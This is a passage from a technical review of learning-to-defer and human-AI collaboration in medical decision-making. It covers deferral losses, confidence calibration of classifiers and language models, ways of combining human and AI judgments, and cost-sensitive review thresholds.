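The first term of the loss applies to every case and falls as the network puts more probability on the correct answer. The second applies only to cases the human got right and falls as the network puts more probability on deferring. If the human was wrong, putting probability on deferring doesn't reduce the loss and leaves less for the correct answer, so training lowers the probability of deferring. If the human was right, putting probability on either option reduces the loss. The two probabilities can add up to at most 1, so the loss is smallest when each is one half.

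This loss leads to the optimal rule. Averaged over many cases that look the same to the network, it becomes

−Σ ηₖ ln p(k) − α ln p(defer)

The weights ηₖ add up to 1, so all the weights together add up to 1 + α. A sum of this form is smallest when each probability is proportional to its weight, which gives

p(k) = ηₖ / (1 + α) and p(defer) = α / (1 + α)

Every option has the same denominator, so deferring has the highest probability exactly when α is larger than every ηₖ. A surrogate loss with this property is *consistent*. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) derives the same result for a human whose accuracy changes over time.

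Suppose a certain type of photograph shows melanoma 70% of the time, and the dermatologist is right on 80% of photographs of that type. The ideal outputs are 0.7/1.8 = 0.39 for melanoma, 0.3/1.8 = 0.17 for a harmless mole and 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 for deferring, so the case goes to the dermatologist.

Consistency assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent the best solution. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues constructed a problem in which a straight-line classifier and a straight-line router can together make no errors, but the earlier methods all failed to find such a pair. They also prove that, under a standard assumption of computer science, no fast algorithm can find one in general. They propose an exact search, which works for datasets of moderate size, and a new surrogate loss.

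### Human accuracy above 100%

The network's output for deferring is not itself the human's chance of being right. Rearranging the formula gives

α = p(defer) / (1 − p(defer))

In the melanoma example this is 0.44/0.56, or 80%, which is correct. But the formula gives a valid probability only if p(defer) is at most one half, and the softmax function allows higher values. For example, if the network outputs 0.6, the formula puts the human's chance of being right at 150%.

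Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, trained such a network on small photographs in ten classes, with a simulated human who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the others. The estimate of the human's accuracy exceeded 100% on 39.4% of test images. Small errors also grow when p(defer) is converted into an estimate of accuracy. If the human is always right, p(defer) should be 0.5, but an output of 0.48 lowers the estimate to 92%.

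Capping the estimates at 100% doesn't solve the problem, because a human whose estimate was capped may be right only 75% of the time. With the cap, Verma and Nalisnick measured a *calibration error* of 7.58%. This is the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy, after sorting cases into bins by estimate.

Their repair is a *one-versus-all* loss, which turns the task into separate yes-or-no questions. The network estimates whether each possible answer is correct and whether the human is right. It converts each score g into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), which always lies between 0 and 1. The human's score, called the deferral score, adds ln(1 + e⁻ᵍ) to the loss if the human was right and ln(1 + eᵍ) if not, so it depends only on the human's record. The router still defers when the deferral score is the highest.

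This loss is also consistent, and it reduced the calibration error to 3.01%, but the probabilities of the possible answers no longer have to add up to 1. Verma and Nalisnick also tested both losses on about 10,000 images of skin lesions, with a second network in place of the human. The model trained with the one-versus-all loss estimated the second network's errors much better, and the overall accuracy was at least comparable.

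Cao and colleagues prove that any consistent loss of this general form produces unbounded estimates if it treats deferral as one more class, so the problem comes from that treatment rather than from softmax itself. Deferral differs from the other classes because the possible answers exclude each other, while the human can be right whichever answer is correct. Their version keeps softmax for the answers and estimates the human's accuracy separately, which gives valid probabilities for both.

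A router can make good decisions with poor estimates as long as they rank the right option first. The estimates need to be more accurate if the clinic also uses them for something else, such as warning a doctor about a risky case or charging for the doctor's time. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that building a fixed charge for each deferral into either loss makes the classifier less accurate, because the loss then rewards it for putting some probability on wrong answers. They recommend training without the charge and adding it only when comparing the two error rates. The clinic can then change the charge without retraining.

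### Where an AI system's confidence comes from

The deferral rule also needs the AI system's chance of being right. An image classifier produces a probability for each diagnosis, but a language model produces text, and there are several ways to get a probability from it.

*Token probabilities* are the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next piece of text, or token, as it writes. If an answer consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of 0.72. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that this is the only confidence signal built into how a model generates text. But commercial providers often don't reveal these probabilities. The probabilities also depend on wording, so a model that is confident of a fact may still assign a low probability to any one phrasing of it.

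*Stated confidence*, the number a model gives when asked how sure it is, works with any model. In a related method, P(True), the model is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true or false. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses the probability of the token for "true" as the confidence, so this method also needs access to token probabilities.

*Agreement across samples* requires asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the answers. If eight answers out of ten agree, the confidence is 80%. Ten answers take ten times as much compute as one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines agreement with stated confidence by averaging the confidence stated in the samples that gave the most common answer.

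Studies disagree about which signal is best, partly because they measure the signals differently. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers of five small open models fixed and changed only the text that came before each answer when they measured its token probability. They scored each signal by how often a correct answer got higher confidence than a wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. Token probabilities averaged 57% when the answer followed the bare question and 76% when it followed the prompt that had produced it. Stated confidence scored 70%, so which signal looked better depended on that preceding text, which many papers don't report. Anyone who uses token probabilities for routing should measure them under the prompt that produced the answer and keep that prompt fixed.

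A model's stated confidence also varies with the wording of the request. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), training a model on human preferences can damage the calibration of its token probabilities, and its stated confidence may then be better calibrated than those probabilities.

Some models now state their confidence quite well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 new multiple-choice questions. These included spatial puzzles, long calculations, exact words from famous books and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five models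 did worse, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 82.7% of the questions. A human volunteer was right on only 70.5% but had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the best models. The researchers treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards separating right answers from wrong ones, which is what a router needs most. The weaker models' results are a good reason to test a model's stated confidence before using it to route cases.

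### Recalibrating the confidence

If an AI system tends to be overconfident, the analyst can correct its confidence using cases with known answers. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes three common methods. Two adjust the logit of the confidence c, ln(c/(1 − c)), and convert the result back to a probability with the logistic function σ.

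- Temperature scaling: new confidence = σ(logit(c)/T)
- Platt scaling: new confidence = σ(a × logit(c) + b)
- Isotonic regression: the best-fitting step function that never decreases as c rises

The analyst chooses T, or a and b, to fit the test cases. With T = 2, a stated 95% becomes 81% and a stated 70% becomes 60%, but 50% remains 50%. Temperature scaling can't move a figure from above 50% to below it, so it can't correct a model that is right only 20% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%. Platt scaling can, because b moves all the logits up or down. A fourth method, histogram binning, sorts the cases into bins by confidence and replaces each figure with the observed success rate in its bin.

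*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compares these methods on small language models. On one set of factual questions, a model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.568. Temperature scaling lowered it to 0.302, histogram binning to 0.147, isotonic regression to 0.075 and Platt scaling to 0.008. On the MMLU exam questions, the same model's error started at 0.176. Temperature and Platt scaling both brought it below 0.03, but histogram binning raised it to 0.232. It makes sense to compare several methods on cases that were not used to fit them.

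Confidence scores can have a calibration error near zero and still not be useful, like the forecasts of someone who gives the same chance of rain every morning. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling (with a positive slope a) don't change the order of the cases, so a model that was more confident in a wrong answer than in a right one will still be so after scaling.

Recalibration can still change who decides a case, because the router compares the AI system with the human. If a classifier is 90% confident and the dermatologist is right on 80% of similar cases, the router gives the case to the classifier. If recalibration lowers the classifier's confidence to 75%, the case goes to the dermatologist.

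The correction holds only for cases like those used to fit it, as *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) points out, and confidence can be very unreliable on unfamiliar ones. An analyst with enough data can fit separate corrections for different kinds of case. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) does this for clusters of similar code changes. Its separate corrections helped with Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression, while temperature scaling was generally ineffective.

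### How finely the router must distinguish cases

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated on average and still mislead a router. For example, suppose a classifier assigns 90% confidence to each of 600 photographs of moles. It is right on 470 of the 500 dark moles (94%) and 70 of the 100 pale ones (70%), so it is right on 540 of 600 overall, which matches its 90% confidence. A dermatologist is right on 80% of both types. A router that uses only the classifier's confidence would send her no photographs, because 90% is higher than 80%. Sending her the pale moles would raise the total to 550.

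In Nalisnick and colleagues' terms, this classifier is calibrated when cases are grouped by stated confidence, but the router needs finer groups. Their theorem on finding the cases where the human is better implies that the router here has to tell pale moles from dark ones. It doesn't have to tell pale moles on the back from pale moles on the arm, unless the human is better on one and the classifier on the other.

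The router also needs a measure of the AI system's confidence, because the human's estimated accuracy is of little use without it. Nalisnick and colleagues recommend giving the router the AI system's output as an input, along with the case. Madras and colleagues did this, but most later methods don't. Omitting the output probably matters less when the classifier and the router are parts of the same network.

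The router has to learn more when the human's expertise is more complex. If a dermatologist is better than the classifier on a few broad types of mole, the router can easily tell which cases to send her. But if her advantage depends on many subtle combinations of features, the router has to recognise all of them. Nalisnick and colleagues note that a router able to do this may have learned so much of her expertise that she is no longer needed.

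### What only the human knows

If the human relies on information that the router doesn't receive, no amount of training will make the router's estimates specific enough to each case. For example, a dermatologist may be much more accurate with patients she has treated for years than with strangers. A router that receives only photographs can use only her average accuracy across both groups, so if the classifier beats that average, the router sends it even the patients she knows.

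Hidden information doesn't always cause a loss. If she were right 85% of the time with strangers instead of 55%, she would beat the classifier, which is right 80% of the time, on both groups. The router would send her every patient, which would be the best choice for each of them. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the loss disappears only if, for every kind of case the router can distinguish, the hidden information never changes whether the human or the classifier is more likely to be right.

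Such information is common in medicine. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) mentions a standard score for patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut that uses nine variables. Physicians also consider factors the score leaves out, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners. A clinic can give the router a simple fact like that, but a doctor's impression that a patient is not quite himself today is much harder to record.

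Even a router that always picked the better judge could fail to combine what the two know, as with DeGroot's two experts. In an example from Pugnana and colleagues, each patient belongs to one of four classes, which depend on two yes-or-no facts. The AI system sees only one of the facts, in the vital signs, and the physician learns only the other, from talking to the patient. Each can narrow the answer down to two classes and is then right half the time, so no rule for choosing between them can be right on more than half the cases. If the physician passes on the missing fact instead of a diagnosis, a model that sees both facts is always right. Pugnana and colleagues call this "learning to ask". Because physicians have little time, the method also learns which cases are worth asking about.

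## Handing the case over, combining the answers, or calling a tiebreaker

A clinic could use competence estimates in several ways. It could give each case to the judge with the higher estimate, merge the human's answer with the AI system's, or ask one human and call a second only when the first disagrees with the AI system. These rules take different amounts of human time, and mistakes that the human and the AI system share affect them differently.

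### Multiplying the AI system's probability by the human's error rates

An image classifier gives a probability for every possible answer, while a doctor often just names one. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, merge the two with Bayes' rule. They first count how often the human gives each answer for each true answer, a table known as a *confusion matrix*. If the human answers i, the combined probability that the correct answer is j is

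P(j) = mⱼcᵢⱼ / Σ mₖcᵢₖ

where mⱼ is the AI system's calibrated probability for j, cᵢⱼ is how often the human answers i when the truth is j, and the sum runs over all possible answers.

Suppose the AI system gives a patient a 70% chance of having a disease, but the doctor thinks the patient is healthy. She mistakenly clears 20% of diseased patients (a sensitivity of 80%) and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones (a specificity of 90%). Multiplying the AI's probabilities by these rates gives 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14 for disease and 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27 for health, so the combined probability of disease is 0.14/0.41, or 34%. If she had diagnosed the disease, it would have been 95%.

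A router that hands the case over compares the AI system's expected accuracy, 70%, with the doctor's, which is 0.70 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.9 = 83%. The doctor's is higher, so the doctor decides and classifies the patient as healthy. Combining the two answers leads to the same decision, because the resulting probability of disease, 34%, is below one half.

The two rules would agree at any other probability too. The combined answer overrules the doctor's "healthy" only if the AI system's probability is above 82%, and it overrules her "diseased" only if that probability is below 11%. At those points, the AI system's expected accuracy overtakes hers. With a yes-or-no question and a one-word answer from the human, there is little to do except follow either the doctor or the AI system, so combining their answers produces no better decisions than a router with the same information. (DeGroot's two experts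 are an exception, because the best use of one expert is sometimes to do the opposite of what that expert suggests.) The router also needs the doctor's answer only when the AI system's probability is between 11% and 82%. However, combining the answers also shows how likely the result is to be wrong. A "healthy" from this doctor on this patient has about one chance in three of being wrong, which might justify another test.

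When there are more than two possible answers, combining the AI system's and the doctor's judgments can improve decisions by selecting an answer that neither put first, which a router cannot do. Suppose the AI system gives diagnoses A, B and C probabilities of 45%, 40% and 15%, and the doctor chooses C. She chooses C for 5% of patients with A, 30% of patients with B and 70% of patients with C. Multiplying each probability by the matching rate gives 0.0225, 0.12 and 0.105, so B is the most likely diagnosis, with 48% of the total.

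Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of photographs that people had labelled online. On CIFAR-10H, which has ten classes, the human labels were wrong 4.62% of the time, the classifier 6.10% and the combination 2.85%. On ImageNet-16H, which has 16 classes and deliberately distorted images, the error rates were 9.99%, 11.1% and 6.62%. In one case a person labelled a bear as a dog. The calibrated classifier gave "bear" a probability of 78%, and the combination also chose "bear", with a probability of 74%.

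As few as ten labelled photographs were enough for the combination to beat both the human and the classifier. Ten examples are too few to estimate the 100 or 256 error rates in the human's confusion matrix, so the researchers first assumed that the human is usually right, about as often as the classifier was on its training data, and then used the examples to adjust that assumption. Another version needs no true answers, only more human labels. The classifier's confidence in each case was essential. When the researchers replaced it with the classifier's bare labels and a second confusion matrix, the combination failed on CIFAR-10H and needed a great many examples on ImageNet-16H.

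The human's confidence can help in the same way, even on yes-or-no questions. The dermatologist does best with patients she knows, and the photographs may not show which patients those are. If she reports how sure she is, and her figures are accurate, the clinic can still follow her on those patients and the classifier on the rest. But this requires her to see every patient, and people are often poor at judging their own confidence.

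Pugnana and colleagues compared handing cases over to a human with giving the human's input to a model, using about 4,400 chest X-rays, each checked for four conditions by at least three physicians. When the simulated human gave only "healthy" or "not healthy", the two approaches were about equally accurate and barely better than the human alone. When the model instead received the share of physicians who had reported each condition, it was up to about 5 percentage points more accurate than handover. The researchers treat these shares as one expert's uncertainty, but the shares combine several physicians' opinions, so some of the gain may come from asking more people. The combined system beat both the human alone and the machine alone only when it consulted the human on at least 95% of cases.

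### Counting the same evidence twice

The formula assumes that, for a given true answer, the human's answer is independent of the AI system's output. This is reasonable if the classifier uses a photograph and the doctor talks to the patient, but if both use the same photograph, the formula counts the same evidence twice.

In an extreme case, the AI system already extracts everything the photograph shows, and 70 out of 100 patients with such photographs are ill. A doctor who sees only the photograph will call some of these patients healthy, but she cannot tell which 30 are. The patients she calls healthy are therefore still ill 70% of the time, while the formula gives 34%. If the clinic followed the formula and called them healthy, it would be right about them 30% of the time, instead of the 70% it would get by calling them ill.

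Handover has the same problem if the router calculates the doctor's accuracy from her overall error rates. The estimate of 83% must be wrong here, because nobody could be right about these patients more than 70% of the time from the photograph alone. A safer estimate comes from her record on cases where the AI system's probability was close to 70%. Routers trained on both judges' answers can learn this, especially if they also receive the AI system's output.

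Nalisnick and colleagues proved that this distortion arises whenever the AI system is ideal and the human's answers carry some information. They then looked for signs of it in practice. If the human and the classifier have independent evidence, a better-calibrated classifier should always give a better combination. If their evidence overlaps, a badly calibrated one may do better, because its errors can offset the double counting. On ImageNet-16H, they used temperature scaling to make a classifier more or less confident, then combined each version with real people's labels. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combination by accuracy, calibration error or the logarithmic score.

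A second experiment used HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images, with trained models in place of doctors. One simulated doctor used only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, while the classifier used only the image. For this pair, the best-calibrated classifier gave the best combination on all three measures. When the simulated doctor was a copy of the classifier, accuracy was highest with the worst-calibrated version. The pattern held in 55 of 56 comparisons when the researchers made the simulated doctors less reliable by adding random errors or a bias towards one diagnosis.

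Combination can still work when two judges share evidence. Kerrigan and colleagues' combination cut human errors by about a third on ImageNet-16H, where they found only weak dependence between human and classifier. They also found that making the classifier much too confident or much too cautious raised the combined error. The two findings are consistent if the best setting is close to, but not exactly, the calibrated one.

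With enough cases that both judges have answered, an analyst can avoid the independence assumption by fitting a model that predicts the true answer from both outputs. Kerrigan and colleagues tried this with logistic regression, which sometimes made slightly fewer errors than their formula but needed far more labelled cases. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) models the correlation between several experts and a classifier directly, and uses the model to decide whether another expert's opinion is worth getting. On two medical tasks and the same two photograph sets, this method needed substantially fewer expert opinions while keeping accuracy high.

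### The no-free-lunch theorem

One might try to do without a joint record by checking that each judge is calibrated, then averaging their probabilities or following the more confident one. Suppose a human and an AI system both estimate the probability that each of 110 moles is a melanoma.

| Number of moles | Truth | Human's probability | AI system's probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Harmless | 33% | 80% | 57% |
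| 5 | Melanoma | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| 40 | Melanoma | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 10 | Harmless | 80% | 33% | 57% |
| 5 | Melanoma | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| 40 | Melanoma | 80% | 100% | 90% |

Both judges are perfectly calibrated. For example, the human gives a 33% chance of melanoma to 15 moles, of which 5 are melanomas, and an 80% chance to 50 moles, of which 40 are. Each judge alone makes 15 errors. The average of their estimates is above 50% for every mole, so averaging misclassifies all 20 harmless ones. Following whichever judge's estimate is further from 50% also makes 20 errors.

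Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, show that some such trap exists for nearly every rule of this kind. Their theorem covers yes-or-no questions and two or more judges, each calibrated on its own. The rule must be a fixed, deterministic function that produces a yes or a no from the judges' probabilities alone. Those probabilities may be related to each other in any way. Success is measured by the share of right answers.

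Under these conditions, a rule that is never less accurate than the *least* accurate judge must always follow the same judge, except when another judge gives exactly 0% or 100%. (If the chosen judge gives exactly 50%, the rule must pick the same answer every time.) Averaging, majority voting and following the most confident judge can therefore all do worse than the least accurate judge. The theorem doesn't show that these rules usually do badly, and the cases where they fail this way may be rare in practice.

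The trap arises because a probability that is right on average can be wrong for the cases on which the judges disagree. In the table, the AI system's 80% is correct over its 50 moles, but of those, none of the 10 that the human gives 33% is a melanoma. So calibrating each judge separately doesn't ensure that a router's competence estimates are right for the cases it has to compare.

Peng and colleagues identify two kinds of extra information that make guarantees possible. The first is knowledge that the judges err independently, which is why a jury's majority vote is better than a single juror's. We can't simply assume this of a human and an AI system. The second is a record of both judges' answers to the same cases and the outcomes. In the example, this record would show that a mole is always harmless when one judge gives a probability of 33% and the other gives 80%, and a rule based on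 the record would make no errors.

The exception for certainty also permits a limited form of collaboration, in which one judge decides every case and the other overrules only when completely certain. If the human decides and the AI system overrules only at 100%, errors in the example fall from 15 to 10. The guarantee does not hold for overruling at 95%, and real judges are sometimes wrong even when they report 100%.

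The result also depends on measuring performance by the number of right answers. Averaging the judges' probabilities never gives a Brier score worse than that of the worse judge. In the table, averaging improves the Brier score from 0.103 to 0.076 but increases the errors from 15 to 20, so a team that checks only the Brier score could adopt a rule that makes more mistakes. The theorem doesn't obviously extend to questions with more than two answers.

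### Calling a second human to settle disagreements

A weighted vote between two judges can't be more accurate than the better judge, because the one with more weight always wins. Adding a third judge removes this limit. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose asking a human and an AI system separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second human decides. At least one human therefore supports every final decision.

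Let h be the accuracy of each human and m the accuracy of the AI system. If errors are independent, the tree is right when the first human and the AI system are both right, or when only one of them is right and the second human sides with that one:

accuracy = hm + h(1 − m)h + (1 − h)mh

The average number of human answers is one plus the chance that the first human and the AI system disagree.

With h = 0.80 and m = 0.85, the tree's accuracy is 0.68 + 0.096 + 0.136 = 0.912, and it needs an average of 1.29 human answers per case. A majority vote of three humans, where the third votes only if the first two disagree, has an accuracy of 0.896 and needs an average of 2.32. The tree is the same vote with an AI system in place of one human, so it is more accurate exactly when the AI system is more accurate than the average human.

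Beating the AI system alone is harder. The tree overrules it only when both humans disagree with it, which helps only if two humans who agree are more likely to be right than the AI system. With independent errors and 80% accuracy each, they break even with an AI system that is right 94% of the time. Above that, calling the second human makes the tree less accurate than the AI system alone. At the same level of human accuracy, each extra percentage point of AI accuracy adds only 0.32 points to the tree's, and even a perfect AI system would leave it at 96%.

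Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets by trying all pairs of humans who had judged the same case.

| Task | Human judges | AI system | Gain over three humans voting (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, dermoscope images | 157 dermatologists | Image classifier | 10.4 |
| Melanoma, ordinary photographs | 145 dermatologists | Image classifier | 8.5 |
| Deepfake videos | 132 online participants | Video classifier | 7.9 |
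| Geopolitical events, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 111 online participants | Statistical model | 10.4 |
| Geopolitical events, ForecastBench | 500 online participants | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5 |
| Rearrest within two years | 400 online participants | Formula using age and prior crimes | 2.3 |

The tree needed 28–44% fewer human answers than the vote, and it was more accurate than votes of up to 15 people on every task. The researchers chose the probability at which the AI system's output counts as a "yes" to suit the tree, but the results were similar when they chose it using separate cases.

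However, the AI system alone was more accurate than the tree on all six tasks, including rearrest, where the AI system was only slightly better than the average person. Most of the people were not experts, and the dermatologists saw only images, so doctors who examine real patients might do better. Still, on this evidence the tree is a cheaper and better way to organise human judgment, but a clinic that cares only about accuracy would have done best to let the AI system decide.

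### What correlated errors do to the tree

By the formula above, the tree should often beat both alternatives. It did not, largely because people tend to make the same mistakes. Berger and colleagues measure this tendency with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 if two judges agree only as often as expected by chance given their individual records, and 1 if they always agree. Their extended formulas give the following results for humans who are right 80% of the time and an AI system that is right 85% of the time.

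| Kappa between humans | Kappa between human and AI system | Three humans voting | Tree | AI system alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 89.6% | 91.2% | 85.0% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 82.4% | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 82.4% | 84.3% | 85.0% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 85.0% |

If the humans err together, the tree loses nearly all of its advantage over the AI system, although it still beats the human vote. If their errors also correlate moderately with the AI system's, the tree does worse than the AI system alone, as it did in the six datasets. The last row shows the opposite danger, where the AI system errs along with the first human and confirms too many mistakes, so the second human never sees them. Berger and colleagues consider this combination very unlikely, and in five of their six datasets humans did agree more with each other than with the AI system. A clinic should still check for it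 if the AI system learned from diagnoses by the clinic's own doctors.

In a more extreme example, *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports on 15 experts who predicted from screenshots which of two designs would win an A/B test, an experiment that shows each version to different users. Their predictions were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of 50 tests. Yet they agreed strongly, with an average kappa of 0.53. The paper estimates that the 15 experts were equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. A tiebreaker from such a panel would mostly repeat the first expert's mistakes and make them look confirmed.

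### The rules on the same thousand cases

The rules can also be used together. In the thousand-case example, the human is right 85% of the time, and the AI system is right on 95% of the 600 type A cases and 70% of the 400 type B cases. The table assumes that errors are independent and that the second human is as accurate as the first.

| Rule | Right answers | Human answers needed |
|---|---|---|
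| AI system decides everything | 850 | 0 |
| Type A to the AI system, type B to the human | 910 | 400 |
| One human answers every case, and the formula combines | 910 | 1,000 |
| Tree on every case | 939 | 1,255 |
| Type A to the AI system, tree on type B | 930 | 544 |

Combining the answers gains nothing here, because the questions are yes-or-no and the human doesn't say how confident they are. It would be better for a clinic that must choose between many diagnoses, or one whose doctors see every patient anyway and can say how sure they are. Where human time is scarce, handing the case over gains the most per human answer. Here, 400 human answers lead to 60 more correct answers than the AI system gets alone.

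Adding a tiebreaker on type B gets 20 more cases right and takes 144 more human answers, a similar rate. Using the tree on type A as well would get only 9 more cases right and take 711 more human answers, so it makes sense only if a human has to approve every decision. On type B, three humans voting would get 376 cases right, compared with 360 for the tree, because the AI system is the weaker judge there. However, they would have to give 902 answers instead of 544.

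A second human helps only to the extent that they don't repeat the first one's mistakes. If the kappa between them is 0.5, the tiebreaker on type B adds about 10 right answers instead of 20. Before choosing a rule, a clinic can estimate the kappa by having two doctors judge the same test cases separately.

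## Setting thresholds under unequal costs, scarce human time and legal limits

The rules so far are based only on accuracy, so they treat every mistake as equally bad. In a skin clinic, a missed melanoma usually does far more harm than an unnecessary biopsy, so the more accurate judge is not always the right one to consult.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients have a disease. An AI system finds 50 of them and wrongly treats 20 healthy patients, so it is right about 930 people. A doctor finds 90 and wrongly treats 110, so she is right about 880. If treating a healthy patient counts as one unit of harm and missing a sick one counts as five, the AI system's mistakes add up to 50 × 5 + 20 = 270 units and the doctor's to 10 × 5 + 110 = 160. The doctor is therefore the better choice, even though she makes 50 more mistakes.

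The AI system may need only a different cut-off. If it gives each patient a probability of disease, the clinic can start treating at a lower probability, which treats more sick patients but also leads to more unnecessary treatments.

### The action threshold

Suppose a correct treatment is worth 5 points, a correct discharge is worth 1, and mistakes are worth nothing. If a patient is ill with probability p, treatment earns 5p points on average and discharge earns 1 − p. Treatment is better if 5p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/6. In general,

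threshold = value of a correct discharge / (value of a correct discharge + value of a correct treatment)

With equal values, the threshold is 1/2. Only the ratio of the two values matters, so 50 points and 10 points would also give 1/6. If mistakes also cause harm, each value in the formula becomes the difference in value between the right and the wrong action for that kind of patient.

At a threshold of 1/6, the clinic should treat a patient with a 20% chance of disease, even though four out of five such patients are healthy. Routing each case to whoever is more likely to be right doesn't account for one kind of mistake being worse than the other. The router also needs an estimate of how often each judge makes each kind of mistake, not just a single competence estimate per judge.

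The threshold also determines when a second opinion is useful. The doctor in the earlier example clears 20% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones. With equal values, she could change the decision if the AI system's probability was between 11% and 82%, so she should decide the case of a patient with a 70% probability of disease. With values of 5 and 1, the range is 2.4% to 47%, and the clinic should treat this patient without asking her. Even if she called the patient healthy, the probability of disease would still be 34%, about twice the threshold.

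### Boundary regret

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, propose a measure of how much a human answer is worth in this sense. Their *boundary regret* is the loss from keeping the AI system's preferred action after hearing the human:

boundary regret = value of the best action given both answers − value of the AI system's action given both answers

The benefit of a human's answer is zero unless the answer moves the probability across the threshold. The value of asking is the average of this benefit over all the answers the human might give.

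Suppose the AI system estimates a patient's probability of disease at 0.40, and the human's answer will either lower it to 0.25 or raise it to 0.625. Both are above the treatment threshold of 1/6, so the clinic will treat the patient either way and asking the human has no value.

Another patient has a probability of 0.20, so treatment is again the better choice. The human's answer will either lower the probability to 0.10 (with probability 0.6) or raise it to 0.35 (with probability 0.4). At 0.35, treatment is still better. At 0.10, treatment is worth 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 points and discharge is worth 0.9, so treating would lose 0.4. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 points, about a quarter of the value of a correct discharge. If the human's time is worth more than that, the clinic shouldn't ask.

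With equal values, the results are reversed.

| AI system's probability | After the human's answer | Improvement in Brier score | Value of asking, threshold 1/6 | Value of asking, threshold 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.25 or 0.625 | 0.034 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 or 0.35 | 0.015 | 0.24 | 0 |

A doctor's answer about the first patient improves the forecast more than twice as much as an answer about the second, but at a threshold of 1/6 only the answer about the second is worth having. Using an audit of whether doctors have information the AI system lacks to decide which patient to ask about would therefore lead to asking about the wrong one.

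The proof relies on the updated probabilities averaging to the original one. For the second patient, 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.20. A clinic that always treats therefore does equally well on average with or without the answer, and any gain must come from answers that change the action. Shah and colleagues verified the result in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

It holds for any finite number of actions. A clinic that can discharge a patient, check the mole again in three months or take a biopsy has more than one boundary, and an answer that moves the case across any of them has value. But one safe option can make every answer worthless. Shah and colleagues simulated problems in which the human's answers greatly improved the predictions but asking had no value, because a safe action was best whatever the human said.

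Boundary regret is an upper limit on the value of review. The clinic gets the full value only if it updates the probability correctly and acts on it.

### The chest X-ray study

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each checked for five conditions, giving 25 pairs of radiologist and condition. A neural network supplied the AI system's probabilities. For each radiologist, the majority opinion of the other four served as the right answer. The researchers then measured, within each pair, whether the images on which the radiologist added most to the prediction also had the highest boundary regret.

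| Reward scheme | Threshold | Average correlation | Pairs with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct actions worth 1 | 1/2 | +0.477 | 25 of 25 |
| Correct treatment worth 5, correct discharge 1 | 1/6 | −0.051 | 15 of 25 |
| Correct discharge worth 5, correct treatment 1 | 5/6 | −0.112 | 0 of 7 |

Extra knowledge is a fair guide to where review is valuable when rewards are equal, but not under the other two schemes. The network rarely gave probabilities near 5/6, so with that threshold hardly any answer could change the action. In 18 of the 25 pairs no answer changed it, so the last correlation uses only seven pairs. Even among the 10% of images on which the radiologist and the network disagreed most, 97.4% had no boundary regret.

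It is safer to say that the correlation disappears than to say, as the researchers do, that it inverts, because the figure for the 1/6 threshold is close to zero and the last one rests on very little data. When they extended the analysis to eight radiologists and six versions of the network (240 pairs), the three averages were +0.470, +0.196 and −0.056. The order is the same, but extra knowledge was still of some use as a guide at a threshold of 1/6.

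### Choosing cases under a fixed review budget

Shah and colleagues compared several ways of ranking images to choose which ones a radiologist should review when there is time for only 100 of every 1,000. The table shows how many points each method gained per 1,000 images over letting the network decide every image.

| Images sent for review | Equal rewards | Treatment worth 5 | Discharge worth 5 |
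|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected boundary regret | 88.3 | 99.9 | 2.5 |
| Network's probability closest to the threshold | 74.3 | 96.5 | 3.1 |
| Network least certain | 74.3 | 76.8 | 0.0 |
| Radiologist expected to add most information | 45.5 | 61.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained deferral rule | 28.9 | 94.6 | 0.8 |
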